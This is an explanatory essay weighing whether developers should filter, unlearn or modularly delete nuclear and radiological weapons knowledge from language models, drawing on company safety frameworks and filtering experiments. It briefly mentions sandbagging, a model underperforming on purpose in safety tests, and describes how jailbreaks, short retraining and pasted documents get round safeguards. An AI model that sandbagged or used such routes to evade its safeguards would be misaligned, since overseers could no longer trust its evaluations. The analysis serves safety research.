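# Whether nuclear and radiological weapons knowledge is worth removing from AI model weights

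## What removal means and how nuclear and radiological threats differ

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast collections of text, some of which is relevant to weapons. Broadly, a developer who worries about this can either keep the knowledge out of the model, or remove it afterwards, or leave it in and restrict what the model says. Developers who exclude or remove the knowledge usually define the dangerous subject as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

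The abbreviation CBRN covers weapons that depend on knowledge to very different degrees. Pathogens reproduce, so skill matters a great deal for a biological weapon. A nuclear weapon needs a material that only large industrial programmes have ever produced, so knowledge alone is not enough to build one. A dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with an ordinary explosive, takes comparatively little skill. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts plan attacks with and without a model's help. The study used one chain of steps for chemical and biological weapons, another for radiological weapons and a third for nuclear weapons.

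Data filters mostly do not make this distinction. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an Anthropic filter that treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one subject. They measured its effect with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and looked for collateral damage first in ordinary chemistry and biology. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), the test of hazardous recall under the heading "CBRN" consists of 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions. According to a passage quoted in Fortune (2025), OpenAI reused its CBRN filters for an open-weight model in 2025, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*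 (2025) names biology as the larger model's strongest domain. The evidence for the nuclear and radiological part of these filters is therefore about other weapons.

Removing nuclear and radiological weapons knowledge from a model's weights might still be worthwhile, but people disagree. Some think there is little to remove, because the important designs are secret and the physics is in any university library. Others would remove what there is anyway, because the stakes are extreme and little seems to be lost by it. Others would rather monitor conversations, with help from the governments that keep the secrets.

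### How a model holds knowledge, and four ways to limit it

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called its weights. In training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) repeated this over 550 billion tokens to train models with 6.9 billion weights each for *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. A fact that helps prediction is stored across many weights, so a developer cannot later remove physics by deleting one part of the model.

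Data filtering avoids that difficulty by acting before training starts. In their work on biology, O'Brien and colleagues checked every document against a list of suspect terms. In the two-stage version of their filter, documents with at least two matches went to a classifier, a small program trained to sort text, which judged from the content whether to discard them. The list alone cleared more than 91 percent of documents, and filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. Filtering depends on recognising the right documents, because the model still learns from any that the filter misses.

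Unlearning comes later, when the developer adjusts a finished model's weights again to make it worse at a chosen subject. One method, MaxEnt, pushes the model towards maximum uncertainty about the next token whenever the text is on that subject. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that retraining on about half a million tokens, a tiny amount, mostly reversed the effect. In cases like this, unlearning has suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

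Roland and colleagues propose separable modules instead. They add a small block of extra neurons for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When a piece of training text comes from that subject, its block always learns from the text, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time. The specialised knowledge collects in the block, which the developer can later delete. Deletion worked about as well as filtering, and better when the researchers hid half of the labels identifying each text's subject. With those labels hidden, the filtered models still predicted the unwanted text as well as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training, compared with 60 percent for the models with deleted modules.

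The experiment's four subjects included nuclear physics, which makes it more relevant to nuclear weapons than most work on removal. But the text came from general research papers and the US Department of Energy's research repository, so a model without the nuclear physics block would have lost reactor physics along with anything of military interest. The researchers also scored how well models predicted text, which is only an indirect measure of what a person could do with them. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, which is small by current standards. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, none of the company's production models uses the method.

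Output safeguards include training models to refuse certain requests, running classifiers over questions and answers, and monitoring accounts for suspicious use. According to Anthropic, these layers "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model", so a user who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) can still reach it. But they are much easier to revise than a training run, and a developer can relax them for trusted customers.

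The difference matters most when a developer releases an open-weight model. Anyone can then download the weights and run and retrain the model privately, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not protect downloaded copies. Refusal training and unlearning change the weights themselves, but O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of retraining, often fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards of this type. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same research, concludes that suppression after training could plausibly work only when users access a model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

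Data filtering still works after a model's weights are released, and so does deleting a module if the developer does it before release, but neither is permanent. An attacker with enough text and computing power can teach a filtered model at least part of what it missed, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

### What each weapon needs and what it does

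A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction of splitting atoms, and some designs add fusion. It needs fissile material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) lists highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium as the two weapon-usable kinds. Enrichment is the industrial process that raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 percent. Weaponisation is the separate job of turning the finished material into a working weapon.

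US law treats knowledge of both stages as secret by default. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of the nuclear material for them, unless the government has declassified it. The documents a bomb designer would most want should therefore not be on the open web, where most training text comes from.

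A radiological dispersal device spreads radioactive substances of the sort that hospitals, laboratories and construction sites routinely use. It needs no fissile material and involves no chain reaction. A dirty bomb is a radiological dispersal device that uses a conventional explosive. A nuclear bomb is millions of times more powerful, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*. Most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and the explosive would do more bodily harm than the radiation. The other effects would be contamination, a costly clean-up and a great deal of fear, which is why the commission calls a dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption".

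The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) predicts that an improvised nuclear device, a crude bomb that terrorists build from diverted or stolen fissile material, would be unreliable and have a low and unpredictable yield. In a major city, it could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The report's expert committee considers a dirty bomb more likely because the materials are easier to obtain and it requires much less technical knowledge, but judges the risk to lives to be "dramatically lower". Removing radiological knowledge from a model would therefore target the more likely kind of attack, but it would hinder attackers less because they need less of that knowledge.

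### A state, a group and a lone attacker

A state can build enrichment plants and employ physicists for decades. Iran shows where knowledge can matter to such an actor. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in May 2025 that Iran would probably need less than a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Weaponisation was slower: in 2022 a State Department official had put it at about a year, an estimate that allowed for "assessed knowledge gaps", and in 2023 the US military's most senior officer spoke of several months. On those figures, which the Congressional Research Service collects, know-how and engineering had become a longer job than making the material. (Airstrikes in June 2025 and from February 2026 have since left the state of the programme unclear.)

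Removing knowledge from a commercial model might not slow such a state down. It has its own specialists and laboratories, and it can retrain an open-weight model on its own documents. It also needs tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice rather than from written instructions, so filtering a model's training text would not affect it. US officials expected Iran to produce material faster than it once could, partly because its engineers had gained experience running more advanced centrifuges.

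A terrorist group cannot make fissile material, so it would have to steal it or get it from someone else. The National Academies committee calls this the "most significant barrier" to an improvised nuclear device, ahead of expertise. Al Qaeda tried to steal material and recruit scientists, but the committee knew of no case in which terrorists acquired a nuclear weapon, an improvised nuclear device or a dirty bomb in the fifteen years after 2008. Help from a state would greatly improve a group's odds, though a state that supplied material could also supply instructions. A model's knowledge would matter most to a group that had obtained the material but had no expert, which is a rare but very dangerous situation.

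AI developers' rules mostly describe a lone attacker with a little scientific education and an internet connection. Amazon's threshold for unacceptable risk, for example, concerns a model that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Such a person is also the least able to get fissile material, so the realistic nuclear-related threat from a lone attacker is a radiological one.

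### When removal is worth it

These considerations combine in a simple formula. For a single attempt at an attack,

benefit of removal = *m* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

where *m* is the chance that the attacker obtains the material, *p*₁ is the chance that an attacker who has it succeeds with a model that holds the relevant knowledge, *p*₀ is the same chance with a model that lacks it, and *H* is the harm a successful attack would do. Multiplied by the number of attempts one expects, this benefit has to exceed two costs: what legitimate users lose, and what the developer could have achieved by spending the same effort on other safeguards.

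Because the factors multiply, a tiny value for one can offset a huge value for another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten thousand groups that try to get fissile material succeeds, that removal lowers such a group's chance of building a working bomb by five percentage points, and that the bomb would kill 100,000 people. Removal then saves half a life per attempt on average. For a dirty bomb, suppose that one in ten attackers gets the material, that removal lowers the chance of a working device by the same five points, and that the device would kill ten people. Removal then saves a twentieth of a life per attempt, so nuclear knowledge looks ten times more worth removing. If fissile material were a hundred times harder to get, radiological knowledge would look more worth removing instead. Nobody has firm figures for these odds, which is one reason the debate continues.

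The first factor, *m*, depends mainly on guards, inventories and border controls, but knowledge can also affect it. A state uses knowledge to make its own material. Gupta and colleagues' nuclear exercise included steps for acquisition and transport but none for production or weaponisation. If a model helped someone with acquisition or transport, deleting weapons physics from it would not undo that help.

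The middle factor, *p*₁ − *p*₀, is close to what evaluators call uplift, the improvement a model gives over other available tools such as a search engine. Removal can eliminate at most this uplift, and less if the attacker can switch to another model, retrain this one or paste in the missing documents. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks, which are expected to kill far fewer people than nuclear ones. *H* has to cover more than deaths, since a dirty bomb that killed nobody could close several city blocks and be very expensive to clean up.

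Removal could make a model less useful to legitimate users, including reactor engineers, radiotherapy physicists, safeguards inspectors and students. Chen and colleagues saw no significant drop in harmless abilities after filtering, but the neighbouring subjects they checked most closely were chemistry and biology, so they could have missed a loss in nuclear engineering. People also have to do most of the work of removal, which includes defining the forbidden subject, labelling examples and testing the result. Few people outside government can judge what is sensitive about a nuclear document.

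Those who think there is little to remove argue that the middle factor is small, because *p*₁ and *p*₀ are nearly equal if a model never saw the secrets and anyone can look up the rest. They also argue that *m* is close to zero for everyone except states. People who would remove the knowledge anyway can concede much of this, because they rely on the size of *H* and on the claim that both costs are low. Advocates of monitoring think the second cost is higher, because the same effort would prevent more harm if it went into watching for dangerous conversations. They can also argue that good monitoring shrinks the middle factor, since removal adds nothing when a monitor has already stopped the attacker, but that argument covers only models that run on a developer's own servers.

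## The case that there is little to remove

The case against removing nuclear weapons knowledge rests on two claims. A model cannot reveal a secret that appeared nowhere in its training text, and a person with the secret would still need fissile material. OpenAI has used both claims to explain why it gives nuclear and radiological threats less attention than biological and chemical ones, and Anthropic has used the claim about fissile material. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has used the claim about secrets to criticise Anthropic's nuclear safeguards.

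The two companies were deciding which threats to measure their models against, and Khlaaf was criticising a classifier, but their reasons also apply to removing knowledge from weights. A developer has nothing important to delete if the model doesn't contain the secrets, and deleting knowledge stops few attacks if the main obstacle is getting the material.

In the formula for the benefit of removal, secrecy shrinks *p*₁ − *p*₀ and scarcity shrinks *m*. These factors multiply, so two moderately strong claims together make a strong case that removal has little benefit. In the earlier invented example, removal lowered a group's chance of building a working bomb by five percentage points and saved half a life per attempt. If secrecy had already kept most of the useful information out of the model, and removal lowered that chance by only half a point, it would save a twentieth of a life per attempt,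 no more than in the dirty bomb example.

### How OpenAI's position changed

In the original version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, OpenAI (2023) grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats into one risk category. The other three categories were cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to rate each risk from low to critical and to release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. A model would score high if it could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a CBRN threat.

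Even then, OpenAI worried more about biological and chemical weapons than about radiological and nuclear ones. It wrote that such help would require drastic action, especially for the first two, because their material requirements "are not as onerous". Its examples were also biological: an introductory biology course, vaccines and a dangerous class of pathogen.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) formally separates nuclear and radiological capabilities from the three categories it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests new models in each tracked category and must have adequate safeguards before it releases one that crosses a set threshold. Nuclear and radiological capabilities became a "research category", for which the company promises to develop threat models and tests. If a model did turn out to have such capabilities,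 OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

OpenAI gave three reasons. It wrote that basic information on nuclear weapons design is public, but the information and expertise needed for a working weapon are considerable and classified. It added that a builder also faces physical barriers, including fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. Finally, it said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Secrecy and physical barriers are reasons to think the danger is small, but the difficulty of studying the subject is only a reason to be unsure how large the danger is.

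OpenAI continued to guard against nuclear requests. In the same passage, it said that it builds safeguards against high-risk questions about weapons and tests how well its models refuse them. It also reused its CBRN filters on an open-weight model that year, so it evidently saw some value in filtering.

### Which criteria the threats might fail

A tracked category has to meet five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta:

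- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm in that area.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** the same kind of attacker could not achieve the same result, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
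- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI does not say which of these criteria nuclear and radiological threats fail, so the reason has to be inferred. It places some capabilities in its research categories because they need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. It includes others because they could undermine safeguards, though they do no direct harm, such as a model's ability to underperform on purpose in safety tests. A nuclear weapon does direct harm, so the problem is probably measurement. That would fit OpenAI's remark about classified study, since a private company cannot easily write exam questions about secret designs or find examiners who are allowed to mark the answers.

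Nuclear weapons might also fail the plausibility criterion, depending on the attacker. A terrorist group's bomb would be net new, but the group would need fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply. A bomb is more plausible for a state that makes its own material, but it would hardly be net new, since several states built one long before language models existed. Nuclear weapons easily meet the severity and immediacy criteria.

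Unlike nuclear weapons, radiological devices need no secret weapon design, so it is easier to test models for knowledge of them, and Gupta and colleagues have already run an exercise on radiological attacks with non-experts. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects most dirty bombs to release too little radiation to kill anyone. Most could therefore meet the severity criterion only by causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a lot for one device. The risk may not be net new either, because building these devices took comparatively little skill before AI.

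If this reading is right, OpenAI put the nuclear threat in this category because it is severe but hard to measure, and the radiological threat because it may not be severe enough, even though it is easier to measure. The difficulty of measuring a threat is not evidence of how much a model knows, so the research label cannot show that there is little to remove. That argument has to rest directly on secrecy and scarcity.

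### The 2026 framework

OpenAI repeated those two arguments in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document again describes the expertise for a working nuclear weapon as "significant, and classified", and again cites physical barriers such as access to fissile material. It omits OpenAI's earlier remark that basic design information is public, which is the main qualification to the argument from secrecy.

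The new framework covers all four CBRN threats, but the upper tiers of its rating scale cover only biological and chemical ones. A Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A Tier 3 model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a new pathogen, or can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A model that helped a novice with a radiological device would not fit the Tier 2 description, however much help it gave.

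This omission is harder to justify than the 2025 decision, because the legal framework uses a much lower bar for harm. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A dirty bomb that closed part of a business district could plausibly cost a billion dollars without killing many people. OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models for both nuclear and radiological risks, but it describes only obstacles to building a nuclear weapon.

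### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic came to a similar position later. Its May 2025 policy still set capability thresholds for all four types of CBRN weapons. Two months earlier, the company had added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, then narrowed the subject to chemical and biological weapons "for the time being". A footnote says that knowledge can speed up the development of those weapons much more, whereas radiological and nuclear threats are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". Anthropic does not mention secrecy there, so its argument depends only on *m*. Anthropic adds that it is working closely with the Department of Energy to make sure it models nuclear risks adequately.

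An appendix to the same report describes how Anthropic chooses which threats to prioritize. Anthropic looks for threats that are both likely and damaging, and for a clear way in which AI adds to the risk. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Nuclear and radiological terrorism would rank low based on its history, since the National Academies committee knew of no successful case in the fifteen years after 2008. But most of those years came before capable language models, so they are weak evidence about what such models could change.

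Anthropic has kept this narrower scope. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. Its next risk report, from August, again covers only those two, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. No nuclear threshold directly replaces the old one for state programmes. A separate threshold for automated research mentions weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates it only on AI research. The argument from materials is weakest for states, because some can produce the materials themselves.

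Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, still puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse under a single heading. That version dates from 17 April 2026, when the company added a new type of capability level in some domains, according to an updated post (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers an earlier model, describes one threat-modelling exercise for all four threats. The exercise looked for ways the model could help attackers enough to cause additional severe harm.

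*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with policies of this kind, including Meta and xAI. The table compares four of the twelve and includes the separate framework that Anthropic published to comply with California's law. That framework still covers all four threats.

| Developer and document | Nuclear and radiological threats | Weapons named in the capability thresholds |
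|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Research category | Biological and chemical |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | In scope | Biological and chemical, in Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No threshold of their own | Chemical and biological |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | In scope | All four |
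| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Part of a single CBRN domain | All four, under one heading |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Part of a single CBRN category | All four, in one threshold |

A test can cover less than its heading suggests. Amazon's test of hazardous recall, for example, contained only biology and chemistry questions. The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic also does not add much evidence that there is little to remove, because neither company's explanation cites a measurement of what its models know about nuclear weapons. Both companies consult the US government, so they may have reasons they cannot publish.

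### Khlaaf's criticism and Anthropic's reply

Khlaaf, whose background is in nuclear safety, makes the argument from secrecy most directly. Anthropic had introduced a classifier, built with government help, to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she regards the promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon as "a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

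In WIRED in 2025 she applied the same reasoning to tests. If government experts question a model at length and get nothing dangerous out of it, the reason may be that their questions were thorough and the safeguards worked, or that the model had never read the secrets. In the second case, the result would be the same even with poor questions and no safeguards. The test would show only that the secrets were absent, not whether the same questions would expose a model that had learned them.

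That point is sound, and it also applies to tests of removal. A filtered model's failure on nuclear questions is evidence of removal only if a similar unfiltered model can answer them. Roland and colleagues could judge their methods because they had an ordinary model for comparison. The same comparison for nuclear secrets would require a model that had learned the secrets, which probably only a government could train.

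Khlaaf's conclusion about the classifier depends on the "if", and secrecy law cannot settle whether that condition is true, because a leaked or accidentally released document can legally remain Restricted Data while copies of it are on the web. A model would learn from it as from any other page, and a developer without a security clearance might not recognise it. How much information has become public in this way is an empirical question.

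A model could provide uplift even if it contained no secrets. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that basic design information is public. A model might still save a group time by collecting and explaining that information. Whether this help matters depends on how complete the public information is and how hard it is to use without a model.

Anthropic replied to Khlaaf that it builds safeguards for future risks as well as present ones. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* similarly says that as models become more capable, the company needs to watch whether they can give users "dangerous technical knowledge". This leaves her point about existing models largely unanswered, but it identifies a weakness in the argument from secrecy, which could hold for one model but not its successor.

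That could happen through new training data. Anthropic says it already offers Claude to people with security clearances on US Secret and Top Secret networks. Retraining a model on classified text would put that text into its weights, though running the model on a classified network does not. It could also happen through reasoning, because a sufficiently capable model might use public physics to work out something it had never read. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that the field was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science".

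If the main worry is that a model could reason its way to a fact, Anthropic's reply supports a classifier more than removal. The model could still derive the fact after a developer deleted every document containing it, but a classifier could block the answer. New training data is a better reason for removal, because a developer can filter that data before the model learns from it.

### Secrecy and scarcity as separate arguments

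The claims about secrecy and scarcity are independent, which makes the position hard to refute for nuclear weapons. Removal makes a difference only when secrets have leaked into the model and an attacker has fissile material. Most would-be attackers have no such material even if some secrets have leaked, and a group that steals it may still be unable to learn from the model what to do next.

But the scarcity of fissile material and the secrecy of weapon designs support different conclusions. Scarcity shows that removal would rarely prevent an attack, because even a complete weapon design is useless to someone without fissile material. It does not show that there is little to remove, since a model could still contain such a design. Only secrecy affects what the model contains. If secrecy has worked perfectly, a filter for nuclear weapons can delete only public information, and whether to delete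 it depends on how much it would help an attacker and how much legitimate users would miss it.

Scarcity of material stops nearly everyone except states, while secrecy matters most for the rare group that has already obtained the material. Such a group would have every reason to look for the knowledge it lacks, so the average would-be attacker is a poor guide to the value of removal in that case. A developer that relies on scarcity depends on guards and border controls it does not run.

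Neither claim works well for radiological devices, which need neither a secret weapon design nor fissile material. Anthropic's broader phrase, "access to materials", does include radioactive substances in civilian use, but the National Academies committee pointed out that these are easier to get. Someone who thinks little radiological knowledge is worth removing needs a different argument, for instance that the devices are so simple that a model adds almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks, which counts against that argument.

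## The case for removing it anyway

Someone can accept that removal would rarely stop a nuclear attack and still favour it. A nuclear explosion in a city would do so much harm that removal's benefit could outweigh its drawbacks even if the other factors in the formula are small. With the lower of the earlier invented figures for a nuclear bomb, removal saves one life for every twenty attempts, which makes it worthwhile if it takes little computing time and nobody misses the text.

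Removal looks even more worthwhile for open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company cannot add safeguards to released weights or revoke access to them. A company that runs its own model can wait to add a classifier until secrets leak or models get better at reasoning about weapons, but a company that releases weights has to decide beforehand how to guard against every later attempt by anyone who keeps a copy. OpenAI apparently treats nuclear threats as a research category because they are hard to measure. For open weights, that uncertainty is a reason to remove the knowledge, since nobody can correct a mistake after release.

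The consultancy AE Studio, which worked with Anthropic to develop the removable modules described earlier, makes a similar argument. *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, its newsletter about that research, describes refusal training as "asking the model nicely not to use" a capability it still has. Judd Rosenblatt, one of the researchers, also made the argument in the Wall Street Journal, where, according to AE Studio, he proposed that the United States build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous capabilities before release.

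Supporters can also argue that deleting text relevant to nuclear weapons should barely affect a model's other abilities, because such text must be a tiny share of its training data. That is plausible, though the figures in the research do not establish it. Roland and colleagues gave nuclear physics 0.25 percent of their training text, but they chose that share for the experiment rather than measuring it in a real collection.

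Supporters can also argue that filtering for a second subject needs little more computing power, because a developer that filters for biology already scans every document. The main requirement is expertise. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter to recognise biology, and a filter like theirs will miss nuclear text until someone supplies nuclear terms and examples.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

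The best evidence that a CBRN filter can be selective while using little compute is an experiment that Chen and colleagues published in August 2025. They first compared six methods of recognising harmful documents. One used a small language model that they had trained on labelled examples. Others used a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to flag documents that matched a written description of forbidden content. Another used a "canary" model that specialised in harmful text, and flagged any document that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The methods that needed the least compute were a simple classifier based on word patterns and a search for names on a watch list.

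To compare these methods, the researchers needed documents they knew were harmful or harmless. They had none, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, served as the harmless documents. A version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The researchers scored each method by its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored 0.96, and the small trained model scored 0.94. The researchers used the small model because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole training set would have cost too much.

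Chen and colleagues also tried combining two methods. Adding the watch list made no consistent difference. Adding a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly raised the trained model's score on harmful questions, which the filtering was meant to lower, even though this classifier had ranked first in the earlier comparison. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Anyone building a nuclear filter would face the same problem, and a good score on artificial examples would not show that the filter works on real text.

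Next, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the unfiltered text and the other on the filtered text. Both models saw the same number of documents, because the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool. A difference between the two would therefore come from what the filter removed, not from less training.

At the chosen setting, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. That is only 2.9 percentage points, but the questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing would still get about 25 percent right. The filter can only reduce the part above 25:

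relative fall = 1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the fall could be as small as 25 percent or as large as 41 percent if both scores were at the edges of their margins.

If a model picks at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer, these scores mean that the unfiltered model had learned about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered model about 8. The filter therefore removed about a third of the knowledge from a model that had little of it. The researchers could have set the filter to delete more, but they wanted a setting with no significant loss on their harmless tests.

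None of this was about nuclear weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, with no nuclear or radiological section. Chen and colleagues used WMDP first as the source of harmful examples for comparing classifiers and then to measure what the filtered model had lost. A filter that missed every nuclear document could have done just as well in both tests. The researchers also checked samples of the flagged documents by hand and found the kind of CBRN material they were looking for, but did not say how much of it was nuclear.

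A nuclear section would be hard for outsiders to write. Li and colleagues did not want to publish a guide to weapons, so they wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge and removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. Few people without a security clearance know where the dangerous knowledge begins for nuclear weapons. A government could write such a test and keep it secret, but then other researchers could not use it to check a developer's claims.

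### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has used a CBRN filter on released models, but has published much less about how well it works. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* says the company uses its moderation tool and safety classifiers to exclude certain training data, including CBRN material. It adds that most of the company's effective safety work comes after this stage, because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. OpenAI reused these filters for its open-weight gpt-oss models. For those models, the company also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

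OpenAI then retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker could do with it. It made one version for biology and chemistry and another for cybersecurity. Those are the misuse categories OpenAI tracks, so the exercise doesn't show what the model knew about nuclear weapons.

Even for biology, outsiders could not tell whether the filter had worked. One contributor to *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, an online discussion of gpt-oss, saw no substantial drop on any biology task, including a virology test where a good filter should have made a difference. The contributor guessed that the filter did very little, but put the chance of a big effect at 40 percent. According to another comment, OpenAI had not said how much data it removed or how sophisticated its filter was, and a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets.

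OpenAI's decision to reuse the filter suggests that filtering is cheap enough for a leading developer. But if other developers release comparable models without a similar filter, an attacker can use one of those instead. The safety section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's open-weight models, describes filtering for personal information and other sensitive data to protect privacy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to later models. Neither description mentions weapons.

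### A removable module for nuclear physics

Roland and colleagues did test a nuclear subject, using the removable modules described earlier. They published the method in July 2026 and call it GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer adds up the output of its core, the neurons that handle every subject, and the output of any modules that are switched on:

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ · module₂(*x*) + …

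*x* is the layer's input, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment, training updated the shared weights half the time it used sensitive text and every time it used general text. One time in five on general text, it also included a randomly chosen module so that the model would learn to work with or without it.

Choosing how often the shared weights learn from sensitive text involves a tradeoff. Roland and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment on children's stories, treating topics such as alien encounters as sensitive. When the shared weights never learned from those stories, deleting the modules made the model forget the topics best, but it did worse on everything else. Letting the shared weights always learn from them made general performance nearly perfect but left much more knowledge of the topics in the model after deletion.

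The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights. It was trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general research papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. The nuclear papers came from arXiv, a public archive, and the Department of Energy's repository.

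Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. They recorded how well an ordinary model predicted each subject throughout its training, then found the point at which it had done as well as the altered model:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to match the altered model / the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the altered model predicts the subject as well as the finished ordinary model. For a subject the developer wants to remove, lower is better. Roland and colleagues published the following figures on AE Studio's website, comparing GRAM with a rival method, LoRA. For LoRA, the researchers trained a model on general text alone and then added a small removable adapter for each subject.

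| Text | GRAM, only virology kept | GRAM, all modules on | LoRA, only virology kept | LoRA, all adapters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Lisp code | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Without its nuclear module, the model still predicted nuclear physics as well as an ordinary model that was 65 percent of the way through training. Models improve fastest early in training, so the ordinary model had already made most of its progress by then. This result falls far short of AE Studio's description of knowledge that can be "verifiably absent" from a model.

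The shared weights had learned from some of the nuclear text, but that explains only a little of what remained. The rival method's underlying model never trained on the nuclear papers and still scored 0.60. Most of the remaining ability must have come from general text. Some of it is a grasp of English and mathematics, which helps a model predict a physics paper without understanding the physics. In one sample sentence about fission, deleting the module made the technical terms harder to predict but hardly affected the ordinary words. Some of the remaining ability could still be real nuclear knowledge. The researchers labelled whole datasets, not individual documents, so an educational web page about fission would have counted as general text.

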